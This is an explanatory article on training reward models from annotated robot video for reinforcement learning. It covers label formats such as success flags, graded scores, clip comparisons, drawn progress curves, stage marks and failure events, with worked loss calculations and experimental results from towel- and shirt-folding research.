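# Learning reward functions from annotated video for reinforcement learning

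## What is a learned reward, and why learn one from video?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. Most physical tasks have no score, so researchers train a neural network, called a reward model, to supply one. They give it video of the task and people's judgements of how well the task is going, and it learns to predict such judgements for unlabelled video. A robot can then practise the task using these predictions as its reward.

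### The basic terms

The learner is called the agent, for instance a robot together with its control program. At each time step the world is in some state, which for a towel on a table would include the position of every fold and hidden layer. The agent rarely has access to the full state. Instead it gets an observation, such as a camera image, which doesn't show the underside of the towel. The agent takes an action, such as closing the gripper or moving the left arm two centimetres, then the world changes and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule that picks the actions, and nowadays it is usually another neural network. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including its observations and, where possible, its actions.

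The agent's objective is the sum of rewards over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, this sum, the discounted return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Take an attempt of three steps that earns 0, 0 and then 1 for a finished fold. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A different attempt earns 0.5 straight away for a sloppy half-measure and nothing afterwards, so its return is 0.5 and the patient attempt wins. Lower γ to 0.5 and the order flips, because the finished fold is now worth only 0.25. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent as becoming more far-sighted as γ approaches one.

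The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. In the patient attempt above, the value is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 one step later and 1 just before the last reward. Most algorithms learn an estimate of value because the estimate lets them credit an early action for a reward that comes much later.

An agent can learn online, by acting and observing what happens, or offline, from a fixed set of past trajectories without making new attempts. Offline learning appeals to roboticists because real robots are slow and break.

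### Scoring a folded towel

It is hard to specify a reward for folding a towel because the robot's sensors measure joint angles, gripper positions and pixel colours, not whether the towel is neatly folded. For other tasks, engineers have added the missing sensor. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking fluids, motion capture for tracking objects and accelerometers for reading the state of a door. Each new task needs its own equipment, and it is not obvious what sensor would work for a towel.

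One alternative is to reward only the final result, but an untrained policy rarely achieves it. *RL-100* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with real robots, counts a towel as folded only if two arms lift it from a random crumple, flatten it and make two precise folds without wrinkles or misalignment. Suppose this takes four good grasps in a row and an untrained policy has a 1 in 20 chance of making each one. It would then succeed on average once in 160,000 attempts, which at a minute each is about 111 days of continuous work. Until then, every attempt scores zero. In the shirt-folding test of *RARM* (2026), a paper on reward models for robot arms, a robot that completes two of the three stages counts as a failure, as does one that never touches the shirt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues for rewards that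 track progress mainly because a final signal cannot distinguish an action that advanced the task from one that undid earlier work.

Another way is to write a formula for partial success. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Deformable Object Manipulation via NMPC-generated Demonstrations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to fold a 24 cm square cloth along its diagonal. Their error term e adds three quantities: the distance between the two corners that should meet, the amount by which the other two corners miss their proper distance, and the difference between the covered area and half the flat area. The robot gets +3 for a step that clearly lowers e, −3 for a step that clearly raises it, and 100 − 200e at the end. On the physical robot, 83.3% of diagonal folds succeeded. But the formula depends on finding four corners in a camera image, and the researchers report that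 corners are extremely difficult to detect once the cloth is badly wrinkled. For their flattening task, they fitted an octagon to the cloth's outline instead. A T-shirt would need yet another formula. Kadi and Terzić (2025), in *LaGarNet*, discuss several rival formulas for garments, one of which needs the distance that each particle of cloth has moved, which only a simulator can supply.

Simpler formulas have a different problem. Covered area is easy to measure from above, but it is the same for a towel folded in half as for one with all four corners tucked into the centre like an envelope, so it can't be used to distinguish the correct fold from the wrong one. (Under the three-part formula above, with distances in metres, the envelope ends on about +32 and the untouched flat cloth on −68, so that formula also rewards the wrong fold much more than no fold.) *Disentangling perception and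 reasoning for improving data efficiency in learning cloth manipulation* (2026) uses covered area as the reward for flattening and calls it "a very lossy representation of the state".

Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) faced the same gap in *SimEX*. In their system, a language model develops robot skills by writing and testing programs, mostly in simulation. One of their half-fold tests requires the towel to cover at most 62% of its flat footprint. They also added a shape rule that one side must shrink to 62% or less of its length while the other keeps at least 78%, so piles fail. The envelope passes on area but fails on shape because both its sides are about 71% of their original length. Their double-fold test, as they describe it, limits the footprint but not the shape. The system passed it in 14 of 25 simulated trials, compared with 8 of 25 for the single fold. Two folds should be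 harder than one, so the looser rule may explain some of the difference, though the towels also started in different positions.

The same work is also the best argument that written rewards are still useful. A simulator holds the exact state, so the program-writing model could invent tasks and write a success check for each. After about ten minutes of adaptation per task on the real robot, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 physical trials on tasks involving towels, plates and barcode scanning. Where a usable simulator exists, a reward formula based on its state may be enough.

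For physical robot tasks, the reward criteria tend to be stated in words. In *ALOE* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies after their initial training, the laundry reward is 0 for a neatly folded garment, −1 for every intermediate step, and a larger penalty if the robot grasps several layers at once, shakes the clothes repeatedly or starts folding before the garment is flat. Anyone can apply these criteria while watching a recording, but turning "neatly" or "shakes repeatedly" into a program is harder. Singh and colleagues base their method on the observation that users often find it easier to judge an outcome than to write code that judges it.

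### From video to policy

Learning the reward from video puts that ability to judge to work. The procedure has five steps, though papers divide them up differently.

1. Collect video. People steer the robot through the task by remote control, or the robot records its own attempts, including the bad ones.
2. Annotate it. People mark how far the task has advanced, whether it succeeded, or which of two clips is better.
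3. Fit a reward model. A network learns to reproduce the marks from the frames, and often from a written description of the task as well.
4. Optimise. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to earn high predicted reward, or a planner searches for actions that lead to it.
5. Watch the result, and label more video where the model gave high scores to the wrong behaviour.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, carried out the whole cycle at DeepMind. They had stored over 400 hours of robot experience from many tasks. For each new task, annotators drew curves of progress for a limited set of recordings, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the curves. They used the model to score the entire archive, including recordings of other tasks, and trained a policy offline on the results.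 The first policies were often poor and showed what the researchers call "delusions", undesired behaviour to which the model gave high reward. Annotators labelled some of those episodes, and the team retrained the model and the policy. After two or three rounds, the reward model's predictions were usually satisfactory.

The fifth step matters because an improving policy reaches situations that the early video did not contain, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested training without this step by gathering all the labels at the start. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies.

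The procedure is practical because people label very little. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Singh and colleagues started with a set of images of success and asked for only 25 to 75 yes-or-no labels during a training run. Their robot learned tasks such as draping a cloth over an object within one to four hours of practice.

### Why not copy the demonstrations?

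Behavioural cloning trains a policy without a reward, by imitating recordings of a task done well. The training data are pairs of an observation and the action the demonstrator took, and the network learns to output that action given that observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no trial and error.

Cloning requires recorded actions, so a robot cannot directly copy a film of a person folding a towel, which contains no motor commands. A reward model can learn from the frames and labels alone. Reinforcement learning still needs actions to train the policy. Offline learning requires stored trajectories that include them, as in the DeepMind archive, while an online agent produces its own.

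Cloning also doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, since its loss treats a hesitation the same as a clean fold. In the data of Cabi and colleagues, about 15% of human demonstrations ended in failure, and a cloned policy would learn from those as faithfully as from the rest. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested plain cloning on T-shirt folding. It succeeded in 8% of attempts that began with the shirt flat and in none that began with it crumpled. They then weighted the demonstrations using a reward model they had trained on labelled video, giving full weight to stretches with clear predicted progress and none to stretches that went backwards. Success rose to 83% for flat shirts and 67% for crumpled ones. The improved policy still imitates demonstrations, but only their better parts, so the experiment is evidence that the reward model can judge data and provides little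 evidence about reinforcement learning.

To outperform the demonstrator, a policy must be optimised against the reward. Some of the policies that Cabi and colleagues trained outperformed the people who had operated the robot by hand. A learned reward can also teach behaviour that has no demonstrator. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons between clips, which took less than an hour of human time.

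### Reward and value

A reward is a score for what is happening now, and a value is a forecast of the rewards still to come. For example, if two grippers have just lifted a towel off the table and it hangs in a lump, a reward for neatness should be low. The value may be high, because a skilled policy is about to spread the towel flat. Under a clumsy policy, the reward would be the same but the value would be much lower.

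Papers on learning from video often blur reward and value. Zhang and colleagues found models that all output one number per frame, which their developers interpret differently, as progress, probability of success, value, or closeness to the goal. Progress labels based on timing are closer to value than their name suggests. With a reward of −1 per step, as in the laundry example, and no discounting, the value of a state is minus the number of steps the policy still needs to finish. A label that places a frame 80% of the way through a successful recording is therefore roughly a rescaled value for the policy that produced the recording.

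The confusion matters when the score is used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to a nearly folded towel and 1 to a finished one, and the attempt ends when the towel is finished. The agent receives this score as its reward at every step, with γ = 0.9. Holding the nearly folded towel still forever then gives a return of 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8, while finishing at once gives 1, so the best policy is never to finish. If the reward is instead the change in score, finishing gives 0.2 and holding still gives 0.

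### Where the idea came from

Learning a reward is an older idea than deep learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the usual problem by starting with the behaviour of an optimal agent and finding the reward it maximises. Ng and Russell wanted the reward and not just the behaviour because they regarded it as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). They also found a problem that has still not been fully solved, which is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

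In 2017, Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, instead of from demonstrations. They trained a network to assign rewards whose sum over each clip predicted those choices. On simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert.

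A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the method as a route to alignment, meaning agents that behave as their users intend. Their plan separates learning what to achieve, done by the reward model, from learning how to achieve it, done by reinforcement learning. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The towel task fits the second assumption well. They said that success was not guaranteed, and they set aside the question of whose intentions should count.

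The robot experiments of Singh, Cabi and their colleagues followed in 2019 and used a separate reward model for each task. Many of the newer systems in the 2026 survey start from a large pretrained model that takes video and a written instruction, so one network can score many tasks.

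## What can annotators mark on a video, and how does a model learn from it?

A person watching a video of a robot folding a towel can mark whether the towel ended up folded, how good the fold is, whether this attempt was better than the last one, and when the flattening ended and the folding began. Each of these is a different kind of label and needs its own loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

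People can judge things that a clock or a sensor misses. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of how stable a grasp is and whether a contact is acceptable. They also warn that dense labelling by hand is expensive and subjective. Most label formats therefore ask annotators for much less than a carefully chosen score for each frame.

### Success or failure

The label that takes the least effort is a yes or no. The annotator watches an attempt, or looks at a single frame, and says whether the task is done. The model outputs a probability of success p, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log p if the label is "success" and −log(1 − p) if it is "failure", with natural logarithms. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the attempt succeeded and 2.30 if it failed, so a confident mistake adds about twenty times as much loss as a confident correct answer. After training, p can serve as the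 reward directly, or the agent can receive a reward of 1 whenever p crosses a threshold.

A label takes one keypress plus the time to watch. Singh and colleagues used 25 to 75 such labels per training run in their experiments. As with any reward for the final result alone, the label doesn't identify which part of the attempt was good, so a "yes" applies to the whole attempt, including any fumbling.

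### Graded scores

Annotators can instead grade an attempt on a scale. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels to grade the state at the end of an attempt. Level 1 means no change relevant to the goal, level 2 means a small but insufficient change, and level 3 means good progress that still violates major requirements. Level 4 means the result misses one minor requirement, and level 5 means it meets them all. A towel folded twice with one corner sticking out would probably get a 4.

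The simplest loss for a grade is the squared error, (prediction − label)². If the label is 4, a prediction of 3 gives a loss of 1 and a prediction of 1 gives a loss of 9. Another option is to treat the levels as separate classes and apply cross-entropy to the probability that the model assigns to the correct one. This loss ignores the order of the levels, so it penalizes probability wrongly placed on level 1 as much as probability wrongly placed on level 3.

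Lee and colleagues tested whether the extra levels help the agent, using three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A program used the simulator's reward signal to label the attempts in three formats: success or failure, continuous progress from 0 to 1, and the same progress cut into five levels. For each format, they fine-tuned a vision-language model (a large pretrained network that takes images or video together with text) to predict the label from a video of the whole attempt. They then used the prediction as the reward for improving a policy already trained on demonstrations.

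Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the true reward, averaged over three training runs. The learned binary reward did clearly worse. The true reward in this test was also binary, so a binary reward is good enough when it is always right, and the worse result must come from errors in the learned version. One likely reason these errors matter more is that a binary model's mistake turns a failure into a full success, while a five-level model is often off by only one level.

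Continuous and five-level rewards did about equally well, and Lee and colleagues chose five levels for their dataset because people can assign them more consistently. However, the labels in this experiment came from a simulator, so they contained no human error. Real annotators may interpret the scale differently, with one giving a 3 where another would give a 4, and the model then has to fit inconsistent labels.

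### Comparisons of two clips

An annotator can watch two clips and pick the better one, which requires no rating scale. Christiano and colleagues chose this format mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

The label doesn't say how good either clip is, so training needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Let the reward model assign a number to every step of a clip, and let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for the two clips. Now give each clip a positive strength w and suppose that the annotator picks clip 1 with probability w₁ / (w₁ + w₂). A reward can be negative and a strength can't, so set w = e^R. This gives

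P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by e^R₁, and it makes clear that only the difference between the totals matters. If the choices are independent of each other, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. The best reward model makes this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise:

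loss = −Σ log P(the clip that the annotator chose)

This is cross-entropy again, applied to the question of which clip the annotator picked.

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13 if the annotator did prefer the first clip, and −log 0.12 = 2.13 if the annotator preferred the second. A label that agrees with the model increases the difference between the totals, and one that disagrees reduces it. The slope of the loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of 0.12 when the label agrees and 0.88 when it disagrees, so the pairs that the model gets wrong influence training most.

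Each label covers a whole clip, and annotators don't mark which moment decided their choice, but the model still outputs a reward for each step. With enough comparisons, it learns what the clips annotators preferred have in common, such as an enemy ship exploding.

The formula does not determine the overall level of the reward. If two clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the output to an average of zero and a fixed spread. An arbitrary level is harmless if all attempts last equally long, but if the agent can end an attempt early, a level that is too high makes it prolong the attempt and one that is too low makes it end the attempt early. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks, but they did so because an ending gives away information about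 the task.

The method also allows for ties, uncertainty and mistakes by annotators. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards a pair if the annotator answers "can't tell". The model includes a 10% chance that an answer is random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Without this, one mistaken answer on a pair with predicted reward totals of 20 and 0 would add 20 to the loss. With it, no answer can add more than about 3.

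In the experiments, people compared clips of a policy's behaviour while the policy was still training, and the reward model trained on their answers at the same time. Most annotators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they took three to five seconds per answer. They were told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how many lives the player had left. Before comparing clips from an Atari game, they had to play the game for five minutes.

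The system trained three reward models on different samples of the labels and showed annotators the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged body walk, and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated annotator, which always picks the clip with more true reward, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes it easier for the agents to learn from.

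Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful on all the robot tasks except the four-legged robot. There, human answers were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

On the Atari games BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 simulated comparisons did almost as well as agents trained on the true score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a lot but never reached that level. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained with human feedback beat the same algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, whereas random exploration seldom overtakes one. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

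Comparisons may have another advantage besides human consistency. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model by regression on each clip's exact total reward, which contains no human error, and it still did much worse on the robot tasks than a model trained on comparisons. They suspect that rewards vary so much in size that fitting them directly is difficult. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

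Comparing single frames gave much worse results than comparing clips for the same number of labels. Longer clips give more information per answer but less per frame watched, while very short clips waste time because the annotator first has to work out what is going on. The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds, the shortest length at which answering time grew in proportion to clip length.

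At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36 in 2017, compared with $25 for the computing. But each answer carries little more than one bit of information, and doesn't record how much better one clip was, or when. Zhang and colleagues add that people's preferences may not fit any single consistent score, in which case the formula fits one anyway.

### Drawn reward curves

An annotator can score every frame of a video by drawing a curve instead of labeling each frame separately. In the DeepMind system, which Cabi and colleagues call reward sketching, the annotator moves through the video with the cursor and draws a line whose height, from 0 to 1, shows the progress at that moment. A shaded band at the top of the drawing area is reserved for frames in which the goal is achieved. One person can annotate hundreds of frames per minute.

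The obvious way to train on such curves is to regress on their heights. Cabi and colleagues decided against it after finding that annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but often not on the overall scale. They used the curves mainly as a source of rankings. Take two frames from the same episode, and let s be the height of the curve and r the model's prediction. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame B than at frame A, the loss is

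max(0, r(A) − r(B) + 0.1)

This hinge loss is zero when the model's prediction for B is at least 0.1 above its prediction for A, and it grows steadily as the gap falls below 0.1. If the annotator drew 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.55, the loss is 0.05. If the annotator drew 0.5 and 0.6, the pair has no effect, because a gap that small may just come from a shaky hand.

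The agent could not tell from rankings alone when it has finished, so a second loss trains the model to recognize success. Where the curve is above 0.85, the loss is max(0, 0.9 − r), which pushes the prediction r up to at least 0.9. Where the curve is lower, the loss is max(0, r − 0.7), which pushes r down to 0.7 or less. This loss is weighted ten times as heavily as the ranking loss. Annotators therefore need to agree on what counts as done, but not on the middle of the scale.

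The researchers collected sketches for 894 episodes of lifting a green block, 1,201 of stacking it on a red one and 585 of lifting a cloth. An episode normally has 200 time steps, so at 400 frames per minute the stacking sketches would take about ten hours to draw. Annotators started with demonstrations and in later rounds mostly sketched the robot's own attempts.

The trained model processes one time step at a time, so it can score any recording in the archive. The blocks dataset held 37,900 episodes (193 hours), about 3% of which had sketches for stacking. When training the policy, the researchers drew a quarter of each batch from recordings of the target task and the rest from the whole archive.

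On the real robot, the resulting policies lifted the green block in 80% of attempts and stacked it in 60%. With green objects the robot had never seen, they lifted the object in 50% of attempts and stacked it in 40%. These tests used only ten starting positions per condition, so each attempt accounts for ten percentage points. The cloth policy succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts.

Scoring the whole archive was essential. With the same reward model but only the lifting recordings, the lifting policy never succeeded, and the stacking policy trained only on stacking recordings succeeded in one attempt in thirty across the three conditions. Even recordings of a script that moved the arm to random places helped. Without them, success in lifting unseen objects fell from 50% to 20%. These comparisons change the policy's training data but not the reward model, so they don't measure the quality of the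 sketches.

Sketching also worked without an archive. In a separate experiment, a robot learned from scratch to insert a USB key into a port while a person corrected the reward model. The team sketched 100 demonstrations at the start, and the annotator added about 65 sketches during training. On average over three repeats, the success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

The format suits tasks where a person can reliably tell which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues expect it to fail when the right speed matters or when the motion is a cycle, as in walking. An annotator has no sensible height at which to draw the line halfway through a stride.

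### Stage boundaries

For a long task, the annotator can mark where each stage begins and ends by recording a handful of frame numbers per video. Chen and colleagues built their reward model SARM on such marks. They listed the subtasks of folding a T-shirt: grab the shirt from the pile, move it to the centre, flatten it, fold it, and put it in the corner. A finer list split the folding into five steps. Annotators watched the video from the overhead camera and recorded the start and end of every subtask.

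A formula turns the marks into a progress label for every frame. First compute the average share of the total time that each subtask takes across all the demonstrations. With the shorter list, the shares are 5%, 5%, 25%, 55% and 10%. For a frame in subtask k, the label is

progress = (sum of the shares of the earlier subtasks) + (share of subtask k) × τ

where τ is the fraction of the subtask's own duration that has passed. Halfway through flattening, progress is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.225. When the shirt is flat, it is 0.35 in every video.

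The simpler alternative needs no annotator and labels each frame with the fraction of the recording that has passed. It works if all demonstrations run at a similar pace. But if one person takes 12 seconds to flatten the shirt and 48 to fold it, while another takes 80 seconds to flatten it and 20 to fold it, the same flat shirt is labeled 0.2 in the first video and 0.8 in the second. Chen and colleagues report this range in their data. For a model trained on the same picture with both labels, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for both videos.

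SARM predicts the stage and the progress together. One part of the network is trained with cross-entropy to output a probability for each stage. Another part takes the predicted stage and is trained with squared error to estimate the fraction τ within that stage. The formula above combines the two outputs. The input is the first frame of the attempt, eight frames spaced one second apart, and the robot's joint positions. Only the first frame carries a marker of its position in the sequence, which prevents the model from inferring the time from such markers.

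Chen and colleagues trained SARM on 90% of 700 demonstrations, held back the rest for testing, and compared it with ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from elapsed time. On the held-back demonstrations, SARM's squared error was 0.009 and ReWiND's was 0.019. This comparison favours SARM, because the correct answers came from the same stage formula. A fairer test used 36 attempts by real robots, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. In one failed attempt, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, crumpled it and then placed it in the corner. ReWiND gave this ending a high score.

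On a shorter task, taking dishes out of a rack, the gap was small, with 30 attempts correct against 28. That fits the explanation that elapsed time fails mainly in long tasks with uneven demonstrations, although one pair of tasks is too little evidence to be sure.

The better labels also led to better policies. Chen and colleagues used the reward model to weight demonstrations for imitation. The results on the real robot, out of twelve attempts each, were as follows.

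| Training method | Folds from flat | Folds from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all 200 hours | 1 | 0 |
| Plain imitation of the 20 hours of demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted by ReWiND's scores | 6 | 3 |
| Weighted by SARM's scores | 10 | 8 |

Keeping only the fast demonstrations helps with folding but not with flattening, where speed seems to be a weak sign of quality. Twelve attempts per cell are enough to make the lead over plain imitation hard to doubt, but the lead over ReWiND is only suggestive. Chen and colleagues tested SARM as a reward for reinforcement learning only on a simulated cube-lifting task, where they report an improvement.

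Stage marks don't capture failure. Annotators discarded every video that lacked the full sequence of subtasks, and the team left out those with serious mistakes, so the labels contain no example of progress going backwards. The team added artificial reversals to make up for this, in which a few earlier frames follow in reverse order. Without them, the number of correctly sorted robot attempts fell from 35 to 30.

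Within a stage, progress is still measured only by elapsed time, so if a demonstrator stops to think while flattening, the pause counts as progress. Stages can also look alike. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a robot has to move several objects, the first pick looks almost the same as the second, so a model with a short memory can't determine how many objects the robot has moved.

### Events

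Failed attempts are the hardest to label with a number. If a cup slips from the gripper and falls back on the table, few annotators would agree on whether the robot has lost all its progress or half of it, but everyone can see that the situation is worse than just before the drop. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bases its labelling scheme on this observation.

The annotator marks four kinds of event. In a stall, the task makes no progress for a while. In a regression with recovery, the robot loses something it had achieved and later restores it. The other two occur in failed attempts, when the task makes no progress beyond a certain point or the robot loses something it had achieved and never gets it back. For each event, the annotator marks a reference frame, the interval concerned, and the moment of recovery if there is one. Events are defined by the state of the task rather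 than by motion alone, so a missed grasp is not a regression, because the robot did not yet have a grasp to lose.

The model learns from two sources. Successful attempts without events supply ordinary elapsed-time labels from 0 to 1. The events supply only inequalities. For a drop with recovery, let a be the predicted progress just before the drop, b the prediction after the recovery and p the prediction for a frame in between. The loss is

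(max(0, p − min(a, b) + m))²

where m is a margin. Suppose a = 0.60, b = 0.65 and m = 0.1. A prediction of 0.70 while the cup lies on the table costs (0.70 − 0.60 + 0.1)² = 0.04, and the loss disappears once p is 0.50 or less. Nobody has to say what p should be. Training adjusts only the prediction for the frame in between and holds a and b fixed, so the model can't satisfy the inequality by inflating the frames around it. The other events have similar losses. During a stall, for example, the prediction may stray a little from the reference before any penalty applies.

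Nie and colleagues applied the scheme to about 99,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, of which 46,958 were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, proposed events, and people annotated every retained recording without seeing the proposals. On a subset of 8,146 recordings, the human and model labels matched on the main kind of event in 88% of cases. Another person reviewed 1,370 recordings with conflicts or missing information, and agreed with the human annotator on 1,079 and with the model on 230. The model's labels were decent but could not replace human annotation. In a game such as Minecraft, by contrast, the software can log events automatically.

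To test whether event labels help, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of one reward model and used each to improve policies on four simulated tasks. With elapsed-time labels alone, the success rate averaged over training was 19.6%. Adding preferences between whole attempts left it at 19.4%, while adding event labels from the same extra recordings raised it to 36.7%. With those recordings but the event loss switched off, the rate was 19.1%, so the gain came from the labels and not the additional video. Preferences between whole attempts probably did little because they don't show when an attempt got worse, which is information the agent needs.

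Event labels don't work well on their own. A version trained further on events alone satisfied the most inequalities, 59% on unseen failures, but its predictions within an attempt varied by only 0.002 on average. Its outputs are all close to zero, so the agent receives almost no reward. Adding elapsed-time labels widens the range of the predictions, while the event labels correct their direction. The combined version satisfied 54% of the inequalities, up from 42% with elapsed time alone, but it still misses nearly half of the lasting setbacks.

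The main simulated test covered 40 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of robot-arm tasks. All agents received a reward for completing the task, and the learned models added a bonus for predicted progress. Nie and colleagues compared their model with Robo-Dopamine, which learns from stage-based progress, and Robometer, which learns from elapsed time, success labels and preferences between attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

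| LIBERO group | Completion reward only | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8 | 36.7 | 34.0 | 46.9 |
| Object | 47.4 | 57.6 | 60.6 | 72.2 |
| Goal | 66.4 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 76.3 |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 54.6 |

Adding Event2Reward to the completion reward improved performance by 18 percentage points on average. In the Spatial and Goal groups, the two other learned rewards did no better than no progress bonus, and Robometer lowered the agent's performance by ten points on Goal. The models differ in their training data and in how they were adapted to the tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels the way the four-task experiment does.

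On real robots, the team gave each method 30 minutes of training on six tasks. Three tasks required precisely inserting a plug, a memory module or an Ethernet connector. On these, average success was 60% with Event2Reward, 38% with Robometer and 23% with the completion reward alone. On three easier tasks, including stacking bowls and pressing buttons, average success was 90%, 82% and 67%, respectively. These averages come from three training runs per task.

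Adapting the model to a new real-world task took five successful and five flawed attempts, and marking the events in the flawed ones took about one minute of human work. But the model had already trained on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people, as well as on the recordings that the annotators had gone through one by one.

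## What can be learned from demonstrations without reward labels?

Recordings of a task done well take less work to produce than the labels described so far, because someone only has to judge that the attempt succeeded. They also contain information about the reward that needs no annotation. The demonstrator chose this behaviour over many others, and the order of the frames usually shows the task progressing from unfinished to finished.

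### Finding a reward that explains the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are the best possible behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identified the difficulty that many rewards meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that observing the agent in more environments doesn't rule out the zero reward.

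Excluding the all-zero reward by hand would not solve the problem. Suppose one reward gives a point for a towel folded on the table, and another gives a point for a towel folded anywhere, including the floor. A demonstrator who never drops the towel behaves the same under both. But a robot that drops it will pick it up under the first reward and may fold it on the floor under the second. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) distinguishes such cases from harmless ones, such as doubling every reward, which never changes which policy is best. Many other differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Asking people to compare clips can settle such cases, but it requires more work from them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) similarly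 argues for combining several kinds of data, since one kind may resolve ambiguity that another leaves.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to choose among the candidates. They assumed that the demonstrator usually takes good paths but sometimes takes worse ones, with a probability that depends on the total reward R of the path:

P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

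Z is the sum of e^R over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry rule with every possible path in the running instead of two clips. The objective is to find the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely:

maximise Σ log P(demonstration)

In a task with three possible paths, a demonstrator takes the first path eight times and each of the others once. Under zero reward, each path has probability 1/3, and the log probabilities of the ten demonstrations sum to 10 × log(1/3) = −11.0. If the first path instead earns 2.08 more than the others, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the sum rises to −6.4. No other reward gives a higher sum, so zero reward is no longer tied for best. As with comparisons of clips, the demonstrations don't determine the overall level of reward, because adding the same constant to every path leaves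 the probabilities unchanged.

The name "maximum entropy" comes from the argument for the exponential formula. Ziebart and colleagues described each path by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and required the model to match the demonstrator's average features. Many probability distributions meet that requirement, so the researchers chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preference between paths beyond what is needed to match those averages. The same reasoning leads to a simple training rule in which each update raises the reward of what the demonstrator did and lowers the reward of what an agent with the current reward would do, until the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrator's.

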